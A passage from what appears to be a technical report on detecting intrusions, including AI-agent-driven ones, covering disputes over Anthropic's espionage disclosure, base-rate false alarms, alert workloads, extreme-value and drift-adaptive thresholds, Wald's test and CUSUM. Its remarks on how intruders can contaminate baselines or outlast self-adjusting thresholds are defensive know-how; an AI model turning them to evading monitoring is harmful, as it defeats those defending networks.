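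Outside experts criticised how little evidence Anthropic published. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, details such as addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can use to search for the same attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same complaint, as does a consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Beaumont also said that the techniques were standard ones that defenders could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done.

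Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. BleepingComputer reported, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical information. Private sharing helps the recipients search their own logs but leaves Easterly's question unanswered. The public report has no timestamps or counts for individual targets, so outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90% estimate or work out what the victims could have seen.

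### What each observer can count

Victims, network operators, cloud providers and model providers each record a different part of an intrusion:

| Observer | What it can count | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Logins, commands and database queries on its own systems | The same attacker's work elsewhere |
| Network operator | Connections, distinct targets and bytes | Credentials and commands inside encrypted traffic |
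| Cloud provider | Calls by each credential, across many customers | Activity outside its cloud, and many commands inside customers' servers |
| Model provider | Model requests, text read and written, and requests to use tools, across all targets | Traffic that the tools generate, and work done with other models |

Victims have the most detail about their own systems but may see too little of a campaign to recognise it. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports on a criminal who used a group of AI agents to steal the credentials. The owner of one stolen credential would see at most a few unusual logins.

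A cloud provider can compare activity across many systems. 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, reports figures from MadPot, AWS's honeypot network. Attempts to exploit AI software rose from about 689,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. The median time before such an attack reached a new honeypot fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The counts don't show how many of these attacks came from AI agents.

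In one MadPot session, AWS identified an agent that carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. That rate, about one action every eight seconds, would not by itself rule out a person pasting commands. AWS also saw the attacker try five ways to move data, changing method as soon as one failed.

Linking the theft of a credential to its use can require records from two observers. The honeypots that hrbrmstr helps run gave out 53 fake AWS credentials and recorded who took them. A separate alert service reported attempts to use them on AWS within 10 seconds of each theft. In one case the attempt came from a machine that had never contacted the honeypots, so the two records could be linked by the credential but not by address. This method also needs no threshold, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake credential even once.

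The thief tried the credentials on Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. Cloud customers can count calls to Bedrock in their own accounts. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* flags 500 or more calls by one identity to one model. It could reveal an intruder running a model at the victim's expense, but not a thief making a single call to check that a credential works.

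A model provider has the widest view of an attack like GTG-1002, because its logs cover every target. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as attackers divide work among models. They cite one campaign that used DeepSeek for reconnaissance and Claude for harder tasks, and another that used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against the Mexican government. In such campaigns, each provider sees only some of the requests, which may look harmless on their own. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider sees any of the requests.

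Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange through which model providers, cloud companies and others would combine their signals. To add their counts together, members would need an identifier that appears in more than one member's logs. A model provider knows the customer's account, while a victim knows the address and the stolen credential, and these often have nothing in common. The rising task number that Wiz found appeared at several victims, but even with that and other clues, Wiz linked the attacks with varying degrees of confidence.

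## False alarms when attacks are rare

A well-chosen counting key makes an intruder's activity stand out, but some harmless activity will stand out too, and harmless activity is far more common. When one session in 100 was malicious, 48% of the alarms from a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate were correct. Intrusions are much rarer than that in most organisations, so almost all of the same detector's alarms would be false.

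### The base-rate argument

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, set out the problem for an imaginary network of a few dozen computers. The argument rests on four assumptions:

- The computers write 1,000,000 log records a day.
- Intruders make two attempts a day.
- Each attempt affects 10 records, so 20 records in a million are malicious and the base rate is 0.00002.
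- One security officer handles the alarms, and can tolerate at most about half of them being false.

Bayes' rule then gives the precision. If *p* is the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate:

precision = (*p* × *D*) ÷ [*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *F*]

With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless cases, the precision is 66%. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers the precision only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect detection. The false-alarm rate matters so much because it applies to nearly all records. Judging a detector by its accuracy without considering how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy.

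A large company might handle 10 million sessions a day, 10 of them malicious. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and changes only the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
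| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 8% |
| One in 1.1 million | 9 | 50% |

A likelihood ratio gives the same result. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an alert is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900, times as likely from a malicious session as from a harmless one. That is strong evidence, but the odds that the session was malicious were one to a million before the alert, so they are only about one to 1,100 after it.

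Axelsson's last assumption has the least support. No experiments had tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so Axelsson relied on research in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators would stop trusting the alarms well before half of them were false. Staff do sometimes ignore real alarms. In 2013 a detection tool at the American retailer Target flagged the malware that intruders were using to steal card data. One of the company's security teams passed the alarm to another, which ignored it.

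The result also depends on what counts as one case. Suppose the company's 10 million sessions come from 20,000 machines, and the 10 malicious sessions are on five of them. Counting by machine raises the base rate from one in a million to one in 4,000. But each machine has 500 sessions a day, and if each harmless session has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of machines will have at least one. Counting by machine helps only if the detector combines each machine's sessions into a better score.

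### The trade-off curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Random guessing gives a diagonal line between those corners.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, known as AUROC, the measure used earlier to compare BAYWATCH and WARP. AUROC is the chance that a random malicious case scores above a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

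The area weights all false-alarm rates equally, but the company above can use only rates of around one in a million. That part of the curve covers about a millionth of the plot's width, so it can contribute at most about a millionth of the total area. Two invented detectors show how the area can mislead. Detector A's scores follow a bell curve for harmless sessions and the same curve, shifted towards higher scores, for malicious ones. Its area is 0.99. Detector B recognises 60% of attacks by a sign that harmless sessions never show and scores all other sessions at random. Its area is only 0.80.

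| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | A's detection rate | B's detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100,000 | 83% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 58% | 60% |
| One in a million | 10 | 7% | 60% |

At a workload that analysts could manage, A catches less than one of the day's 10 malicious sessions and B catches six. Small tests cannot reveal the difference. For example, a test on 10,000 harmless sessions would probably produce no false alarms whether the false-alarm rate was one in a million or one in 100,000.

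*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) recommends average precision for teams that can review only a small fraction of their alerts. This metric is the area under a plot of precision against detection rate, and it penalises false alerts more heavily when they are near the top of the ranking. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common attacks are, so a score from a test in which a third of the cases are attacks does not carry over to a network where one in a million is.

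### When an alert is worth its cost

Half of all alerts being real is a convenient target, but a defender might accept many false alarms to stop one expensive intrusion. Let *q* be the probability that a session is malicious after the defender has seen the evidence, *C*ₓ the cost of a false alarm and *C*ₘ the cost of a miss. If an alert on a real intrusion prevents the loss, the expected cost of alerting is (1 − *q*) × *C*ₓ and the expected cost of staying silent is *q* × *C*ₘ. Alerting is cheaper when:

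*q* ÷ (1 − *q*) > *C*ₓ ÷ *C*ₘ

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left are the likelihood ratio of malicious to harmless multiplied by the odds before the evidence, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The defender should therefore alert when:

likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × (*C*ₓ ÷ *C*ₘ)

If one session in a million is malicious and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio must exceed about 100 to justify an alarm. A session just above that threshold has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious.

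By this rule, the detector that produced 10,000 false alerts a day is worth having, because its alerts have a ratio of 900. If the cost of one false alarm is the unit, 10 missed sessions would cost 100,000 a day without the detector. Using it reduces the total to 20,000, half from false alarms and half from the one session it still misses. This conclusion depends on the cost estimate, though. If a miss costs only 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the ratio must exceed about 1,000, so this detector would cost more than it saves.

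The rule also assumes that analysts can investigate every alert. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which a security vendor sponsored, calculates that spending 10 minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would require nearly 94 full-time analysts. A smaller team has to leave some alerts unread, so time spent on a false alarm may leave a real attack uninvestigated. Uetz and colleagues therefore rank alerts and let analysts work down the list until their time runs out, instead of fixing a threshold in advance.

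### What evidence of automation is worth

The likelihood ratio in the cost rule has to compare malicious sessions with harmless ones. Most timing evidence compares machines with people, and a defender cannot substitute one ratio for the other. In the earlier example of shell commands, a gap of 0.05 seconds favoured an AI agent over a person by about 700,000 to 1. A defender who used that number in the cost rule would get a false alarm from every nightly backup, because backups are automated too.

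To convert the evidence, the defender needs to know how common automation is among malicious and harmless sessions. If timing depends only on whether a session is automated, then even complete certainty that it is automated gives a ratio of just:

P(automated | malicious) ÷ P(automated | harmless)

Suppose that 95% of malicious sessions and 60% of harmless ones are automated. The ratio is about 1.6, far below the 100 that the rule requires, and more precise timing cannot raise it. But if only 0.5% of harmless sessions are automated on accounts that people normally operate themselves, the ratio for those accounts is 190. With the same base rate and costs, machine speed alone would then justify an alert, although it would be weaker evidence if employees let AI agents use their accounts.

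Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a rough estimate of the numerator of this fraction in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* They tested the timing of connections from addresses that a router had already blocked as attackers. Of the addresses with at least five connections, 66% had non-random gaps between connections, which the researchers took as a sign of bots. The test looks for correlation between gaps, so it might also flag a person who works in bursts. They did not run it on harmless traffic, so the denominator is unknown.

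### How many alerts analysts face

Analysts typically work in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's alerts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven such centres. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. One respondent reported a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200.

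An alert that analysts call a false positive is often a correct detection. The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where no security event has occurred, from benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches activity that the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow. For example, an alert about an outdated version of Java is a benign trigger if the company knows about the old version and needs it. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most of the 99% were benign triggers. More accurate timing measurements would not remove these alerts.

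The 99% is also a share of alerts, not a false-alarm rate. The detector in the worked example has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, yet 99.9% of its alerts are false.

Yang and colleagues measured the problem directly. They analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose security team had nine members. For the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards, they worked out the causes:

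| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Successful attacks were even rarer than the 0.01% figure implies, because all 1,114 of their alerts came from three incidents, with 1,101 from one compromised database server. Failed attempts make up more than a quarter of all alerts, so the precision depends heavily on whether they count as real attacks. The centre's router handled 45% of the alerts automatically, which still left about 13,800 a day. Four of the 11 successful attacks over the whole period triggered no network alerts that could have revealed them, so the team faced missed attacks as well as too many alerts. The centre runs an unusually open research network, so a typical company's figures may differ.

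Recent figures come mostly from surveys, many of them paid for by companies that sell security products. They vary widely:

- TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to handle them, who investigated 37%.
- Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* gives a median of about 100 alerts a day and a mean close to 1,000, because a few very large organisations raise the average.
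- Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025) reports that 67% of teams received more than 2,000 alerts a day on average, and that teams spent 14.1 hours a week on false positives.

The definitions of an alert and an investigation probably differ among these surveys. The Ponemon figures imply that each person would investigate about 229 alerts a day, or about one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Prophet Security's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. The surveys support the claim that many teams cannot examine every alert, but not a precise estimate of the workload.

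Analysts also make mistakes with the alerts they examine. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees made the correct decision in 83% of cases but could rarely justify it correctly. If analysts were 83% accurate on both true and false alerts, those reviewing the 10,009 daily alerts in the worked example would escalate seven or eight true alerts and about 1,700 false ones.

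### Sommer and Paxson's critique

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why organisations rarely used anomaly detection based on machine learning, even though researchers had studied it extensively and machine learning had succeeded in other fields. They argued that intrusion detection is harder than the problems in those fields.

They argue mainly that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector often learns only from normal activity and has to treat anything unfamiliar as suspicious. That works only if the training data covers nearly everything normal, and network traffic varies too much for that. Even on one network, the number and length of connections can change greatly from hour to hour without any attack.

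Errors also have unusually serious consequences. An online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. An alert may show only that some measurement was unusual, so the analyst still has to find out what happened and whether it matters. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. It is especially wide for timing, because an analyst can't tell from a burst of 56 calls in 141 milliseconds what the caller wanted.

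They also doubted many published results. Organisations seldom share real traffic because it contains private information, so researchers often test on simulated traffic, which lacks much of the odd but harmless activity that causes false alarms in practice.

Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful for intrusion detection. They advised researchers to choose a specific kind of attack, explain why machine learning suits it, and find out what a detector has actually learned. Much of the work since has tried to make the problem easier in similar ways.

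### Ways to reduce false alarms

A defender can raise a detector's precision by using it only where attacks are more common or harmless activity is more predictable. Suppose that administrators' accounts have 5,000 of the company's 10 million daily sessions, including one of the 10 malicious ones. On those accounts, the detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about five false alerts a day, and its precision would rise from 0.09% to about 15%. However, it would no longer cover the other nine malicious sessions.

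An intrusion usually produces many events, so a defender does not have to catch every one. If detections are independent, a strict threshold that catches only 10% of malicious sessions still has an 88% chance of catching at least one of an intruder's 20 sessions. Detections often aren't independent, because an intruder may use the same method each time.

Uetz and colleagues tested several methods of ranking each alert by the alerts around it, using eight sets of alerts. The best single method, which counted the different types of alert that occurred close together on the same machine or address, had an average AUROC of 0.87. Treating irregularly timed alerts as more suspicious did little better than chance, at 0.57. A weighted combination of five methods reached 0.92. In one set of 9,186 alerts, this combination put 43 of the 44 true ones in the top 10%. An analyst would still have to read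 about 876 false alerts to find those 43.

Only one of the eight sets included ordinary activity from a real company. The best results also used alerts that came after the one being ranked, so each ranking has to wait about half an hour. With earlier alerts alone, the average AUROC fell to 0.75.

Nearly all use of a honeypot, or decoy system, is suspicious, as with fake credentials. If half of the sessions on a honeypot are malicious and a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cost rule calls for an alert unless the evidence favours a harmless explanation by more than 10,000 to 1. Analysts then don't need timing to prove malice and can use it to help identify the kind of attacker.

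Decoys on the public internet attract constant scanning, most of which never leads to an intrusion, so defenders get more useful alerts from decoys inside the network. Internal decoys can still produce false alarms. At the supercomputing centre, the security team's own vulnerability scans set off at least 194,518 alerts. Decoys also can't detect an intruder who never touches them.

**Automated triage.** Language models can investigate alerts and close the harmless ones. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents and rejected 73.4% of false alerts. At those rates, it would reduce the 10,000 false alerts in the worked example to about 2,700 and keep nearly all nine true ones. That would save a lot of work, but only about 0.3% of the remaining alerts would be real.

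In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts and let them search the surrounding logs. Five common designs each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, partly because agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they might have searched for the wrong thing. The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and, by its reported scores, wrongly escalated about 1% of the harmless ones.

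The test was easier than a real workload in one important respect, because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. An analyst who escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms.

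## Setting a threshold and deciding as evidence arrives

A defender who can review only 10 false alerts a day has to find the threshold that produces about that many. The usual way is to record normal activity for a while and alert on counts that would be very unusual for that activity. Defenders can also add up weak evidence over many events and alert once there is enough, which catches smaller changes but takes longer.

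### Thresholds based on past activity

The simplest threshold is a percentile. A defender might record 10,000 one-minute counts and set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile, which only 10 of them exceed. If later traffic behaves similarly, about one count in 1,000 will exceed the threshold by chance. The number of false alarms depends on how often the detector tests the traffic. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives the example of a 0.1% level applied every 10 seconds, which produces a false alarm about once every three hours.

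Another common threshold is a number of standard deviations above the mean, but a single extreme count can ruin it. Suppose an account's last ten hourly counts are 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13 and 500, the last because of a one-off export. The mean is 59 and the standard deviation is 147, so a new count of 100 is only 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. A median-based score avoids this problem:

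score = (count − median) ÷ (1.48 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the measure of dispersion that RITA applies to gaps. The factor of 1.48 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when counts follow a bell curve. Here the median is 10.5 and the MAD is 1.5, so a count of 100 scores about 40. The score doesn't work for accounts that are usually idle, because the MAD is zero when more than half of the counts are zero. Those accounts need a plain limit on the count instead.

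Mixing different kinds of account in one baseline can hide an intruder. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, of which 20 run scheduled jobs and make about 5,000 requests an hour, while the rest belong to employees who rarely make more than 200. The job accounts supply 2% of the hourly counts, so a threshold at the 99th percentile of all counts would be about 5,000. An intruder with an employee's password could then make 4,000 requests an hour without triggering an alert. Separate baselines for the two groups would solve this.

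Separate baselines by hour help in the same way, since 200 logins may be normal at 9 a.m. on a Monday and alarming at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. But four weeks of records contain only four counts for each hour of the week, far too few to estimate a high percentile. Defenders can group similar hours, such as all weekday mornings, or divide each count by the usual level for that hour and combine the results. Some researchers also split the data by type of event. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes how Gurjar and Camp used 251 million alerts from a university network to forecast surges above the 95th percentile, with a separate model for each level of severity.

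### Why Poisson thresholds are too low

A defender with little data may be tempted to assume that events follow a Poisson process, because the average rate then determines every percentile. Clustered traffic breaks this assumption. The table compares Poisson counts with counts from a negative binomial distribution, which describes events whose underlying rate varies from minute to minute. Both have an average of 10 events a minute, and the numbers are illustrative:

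| | Poisson | Clustered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 10 | 60 |
| 99.9th percentile | 21 | 50 |
| Share of minutes above 21 | 0.07% | 8.5% |
| False alarms a day with a threshold of 21 | 1 | 122 |

A defender who assumed Poisson timing would expect one false alarm a day and get 122. Real traffic can depart from the assumption even further. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay, 2012) gives the example of a regional internet provider in Los Angeles whose normal traffic averaged about 13,330 packets a second. The variance was about 20 times the mean, whereas the two are equal in a Poisson process. Combining many independent users tends to smooth out a region's traffic, so counts for a single account may be even more clustered.

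### Extreme-value thresholds

Using the recorded counts directly avoids the Poisson assumption but requires a lot of data. Only one of 1,000 recorded counts lies above the 99.9th percentile, and 1,000 counts are too few to show how high a one-in-a-million count would be. Extreme-value theory estimates such rare values from the shape of the distribution's upper tail. Dutch scientists used it to decide how high to build dykes after a deadly storm flood in 1953.

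Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, applied the idea to streams of data. For most distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough level follow roughly a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Their method, SPOT, works as follows:

1. Record about 1,000 values and set a preliminary level *t* at the 98th percentile.
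2. Subtract *t* from every value above it to get the excesses.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. This gives a scale *σ* and a shape *γ*, where a larger *γ* means a heavier tail.
4. Choose *q*, the acceptable chance that a normal value exceeds the final threshold *z*, and calculate *z* from the formula below, where *n* is the number of values and *N* is the number of excesses.

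*z* = *t* + (*σ* ÷ *γ*) × [(*q* × *n* ÷ *N*)^(−*γ*) − 1]

For example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 counts exceed a level of 30, and that the fit gives a scale of 8 and a shape of 0.2. For a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the threshold is about 105. That rate is a tenth of the lowest that 1,000 counts can show directly, but the estimate is rough. With only 20 excesses, the standard error of the shape is about 0.27, so we could hardly distinguish a shape of 0, which would give a threshold of 72, from a shape of 0.4, which would give 177.

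SPOT refines the fit as new values arrive. If a value is above *z*, SPOT raises an alert and leaves the value out of the fit. If it is between *t* and *z*, SPOT adds it to the excesses and recalculates *z*.

Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on public recordings of internet traffic. In each 50-millisecond window, they measured the share of packets that were requests to open a connection, which rises during a scan. They calibrated SPOT on the last 1,000 windows from one day and ran it on the next day's recording with *q* set to one in 10,000. They treated all traffic in flagged windows as malicious, which caught 86% of the malicious flows and wrongly flagged just under 4% of the harmless ones. The setting *q* limits false alarms per window, but each window holds many flows, so flagging one window can wrongly flag many harmless flows. A 4% false-alarm rate would be far too high for the company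 in the last section, which needed a rate of around one in a million.

In a newer test, extreme-value thresholds came closer to their targets. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) set thresholds on normal data and checked the false-alarm rate on data held back from the fit. On four datasets, two of them network traffic, a target of 1% produced rates between 0.96% and 1.14%, and a target of 0.1% produced rates between 0.01% and 0.16%. On datasets with many more variables, the rates exceeded the targets. Both targets are also much looser than one in a million, where errors in the shape of the tail matter more.

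### Drift and contaminated baselines

Normal activity changes as a company hires people, installs software and moves work to new servers. Because of this gradual change, called drift, a detector whose threshold was fitted in January may produce more false alarms or miss more attacks by June.

Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues (2026), in *STRAL*, measured how closely fixed thresholds keep to a target false positive rate over time. They set thresholds on early security alerts to allow 1,000 false positives per million harmless alerts, then applied them to later alerts. In four tests, the later rate was between 1,084 and 3,433 per million, though the highest figure is uncertain because it comes from only 14 false positives. On the complete version of one dataset, the rate was 86 per million, so the later rate can be above or below the target.

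The model that scored the alerts then kept learning from newly labelled examples. On one dataset, the share of important alerts it caught rose from 36% to 40%. The updated model caught 3,000 new important alerts but missed 2,328 of the 5,805 that the original had caught, and false positives rose from 1,400 to 3,517. A safeguard that rejected updates if they performed worse on past examples rejected all 71 updates. This preserved the original detections, but the 3,550 labels used did not improve the model.

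Another approach is to adjust the threshold without changing the model. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses a rule that raises the threshold after each alarm and lowers it slightly after each quiet observation, so the alarm rate settles at a chosen target. The rule keeps false alarms under control when normal activity drifts, but the threshold also adjusts to an attack. If activity jumps and stays high, the detector produces a fixed number of extra alarms, equal to the size of the jump divided by the size of the adjustment. With adjustments of 0.05 standard deviations, a jump of 4 standard deviations produces 80 extra alarms, after which the alarm rate returns to normal even though the attack continues.

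A gradual rise is harder to detect than a sudden jump. In Atarmla's simulations, which had a target alarm rate of 10%, the jump of 4 standard deviations pushed the actual rate to a peak of 26%, while a slow rise to 8 standard deviations never pushed it above 14%. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) limits changes in its threshold to 5% per window, which should make a detector slower to treat an attack as normal but also slower to adapt to harmless change.

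Atarmla also proves that no detector that must tolerate harmless drift up to a certain speed in either direction can reliably detect an attack that grows at up to twice that speed. Suppose harmless activity can rise or fall by 5 events a day. If it falls by 5 a day while an attack grows by 10 a day, the total rises by 5 a day, which harmless activity could do on its own. This is the worst case, and a defender who knows that harmless activity rarely falls that fast can do better.

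Defenders can detect more of these slow changes by monitoring the alarm rate. Each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next alarm less likely, so the rate fluctuates less than it would if alarms were independent. Over 800 observations, its standard deviation was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.06 from the usual formula, which assumes independence. In simulations of a drift that added 1.2 percentage points to the alarm rate, a detector using the 0.4 figure caught all 40 cases, while one using 1.06 caught none.

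A version of SPOT designed for drift has the opposite weakness. It subtracts a moving average of recent values from each new value, and excludes flagged values from that average so that a sudden attack can't shift it. But if harmless activity jumps permanently above the threshold, the average never adjusts, and every later value raises an alert until someone resets it.

None of these methods solves the problem of an attacker who was already active when the defender recorded the baseline. Thirty days of hourly counts contain 720 values, with only seven above the 99th percentile, so an intruder who was busy for eight of those hours could determine the threshold. The median and MAD are more robust because they change little unless the intruder affected a large share of the hours. But if the intruder was active throughout, no statistic calculated from that account's history will reveal the intrusion.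 The defender would need to compare the account with similar ones, or with records from before the break-in.

### Wald's test and the threshold random walk

A count threshold ignores the order and outcome of individual events. Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed in the 1940s, updates a likelihood ratio after each event and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If *D* is the desired detection rate and *F* is the acceptable false-alarm rate, the limits are approximately:

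- Decide that the actor is malicious when the ratio reaches *D* ÷ *F*.
- Decide that the actor is harmless when the ratio falls to (1 − *D*) ÷ (1 − *F*).
- Wait for another event while the ratio is between the two.

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applies this test to detecting scanners. The method, called the threshold random walk, uses only whether a remote machine's first connection to each local address succeeds. The paper assumes that these connections succeed 80% of the time for harmless machines, which are usually trying to reach a particular server, and 20% of the time for scanners. Each failure therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, and each success divides it by 4.

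With a detection target of 99% and a false-alarm target of 1%, the upper limit is 99. Three straight failures give a ratio of 64 and four give 256, so the fourth triggers an alert. Each success cancels one failure, so the test alerts once failures outnumber successes by four. If the assumed success rates were exactly right, a harmless machine would trigger a false alarm about 0.4% of the time, below the 1% target because the ratio overshoots the limit. For a scanner, the test would need 6.6 connections on average to reach a decision.

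Jung and colleagues evaluated the method on a day of connection logs from each of two research institutes in Berkeley, California. The larger one, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had about 6,000 active machines and received 15.6 million connections that day. They compared the test with Bro, the earlier name of Zeek, which flagged a machine after it had tried 20 addresses, and with Snort, which flagged one that contacted five addresses within a minute. The results for the larger institute, leaving out machines that contacted fewer than four addresses and known worms, were:

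| | Threshold random walk | Bro | Snort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision | 96.3% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Detection rate | 96.0% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Average addresses contacted before an alert | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

The test needed fewer than the predicted 6.6 connections because real scanners' connection attempts almost always failed. Early detection was useful because the laboratory used Bro's alerts to block scanners automatically. The laboratory reported that attackers usually compromised a machine within hours when blocking failed, compared with days or weeks when blocking worked.

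However, the comparison favours the new test. Nobody knew for certain which machines were scanners, so the researchers counted a machine as a likely scanner if more than 80% of the addresses it tried had failed to respond. The test measures almost the same property, and the researchers acknowledge that the argument is nearly circular. The low detection rates for Bro and Snort depend largely on the machines counted this way.

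The precision was also high partly because scanners made up 22% of the machines in the comparison. The test's false-alarm rate was about 1.1%, so if only one machine in 10,000 had been a scanner, fewer than 1% of the test's alerts would have been correct. A defender can compensate by setting a stricter limit. For a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the limit is 990,000, which a machine reaches after ten straight failures instead of four.

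That calculation assumes that connections succeed or fail independently, but failures often share a cause. A web crawler following old links may fail many times in a row. Of the 33 harmless machines that the test initially flagged at the laboratory, 29 were crawlers or proxies, which pass on requests for many users. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) addresses networks where machines and services come and go, which can also make harmless connections fail.

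The test doesn't depend on speed, so it can detect a scanner that tries only a few addresses an hour, but it can't use speed as evidence. In *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008) developed a related test that examines how quickly a machine contacts new destinations. It suits fast-spreading worms, and it may help with an intruder who rarely fails to connect because they have found a list of real machines.

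### The cumulative sum

Once Wald's test has decided that a machine is harmless, it stops. That is a problem for an account that behaves normally for two years before someone steals its password. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps watching for a change. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories. After each interval, the defender updates a running total *S*:

*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − *k*)

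Here *x* is the latest count and *k* is a reference level between the normal rate and the rate expected in an attack. Counts above *k* raise *S* and counts below it lower *S*, but never below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later attack. The detector raises an alert when *S* reaches a threshold *h*.

If an account normally produces 10 events a minute and an attack raises this to 16, the midpoint of 13 is a good choice for *k*. In normal conditions *S* tends to fall by 3 a minute and stays near zero. During the attack it rises by an average of 3 a minute, so with *h* at 30 an alert takes about 10 minutes. One possible sequence is:

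| Minute of the attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Count | 17 | 14 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| *S* | 4 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 18 | 21 | 25 | 27 | 32 |

No single count exceeds 21, the Poisson threshold from earlier, so a detector that tested each minute separately would have missed this attack. However, an attack that raises the rate only to 12 will rarely trigger a CUSUM alert, because that rate is below *k*.

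The time from the start of an attack to the alert is the detection delay. Raising *h* makes it longer but also lengthens the average time between false alarms, which is how long the detector runs on normal activity, on average, before it raises an alert by chance. The table gives approximate values for the same account, using the Poisson and clustered counts from the earlier comparison:

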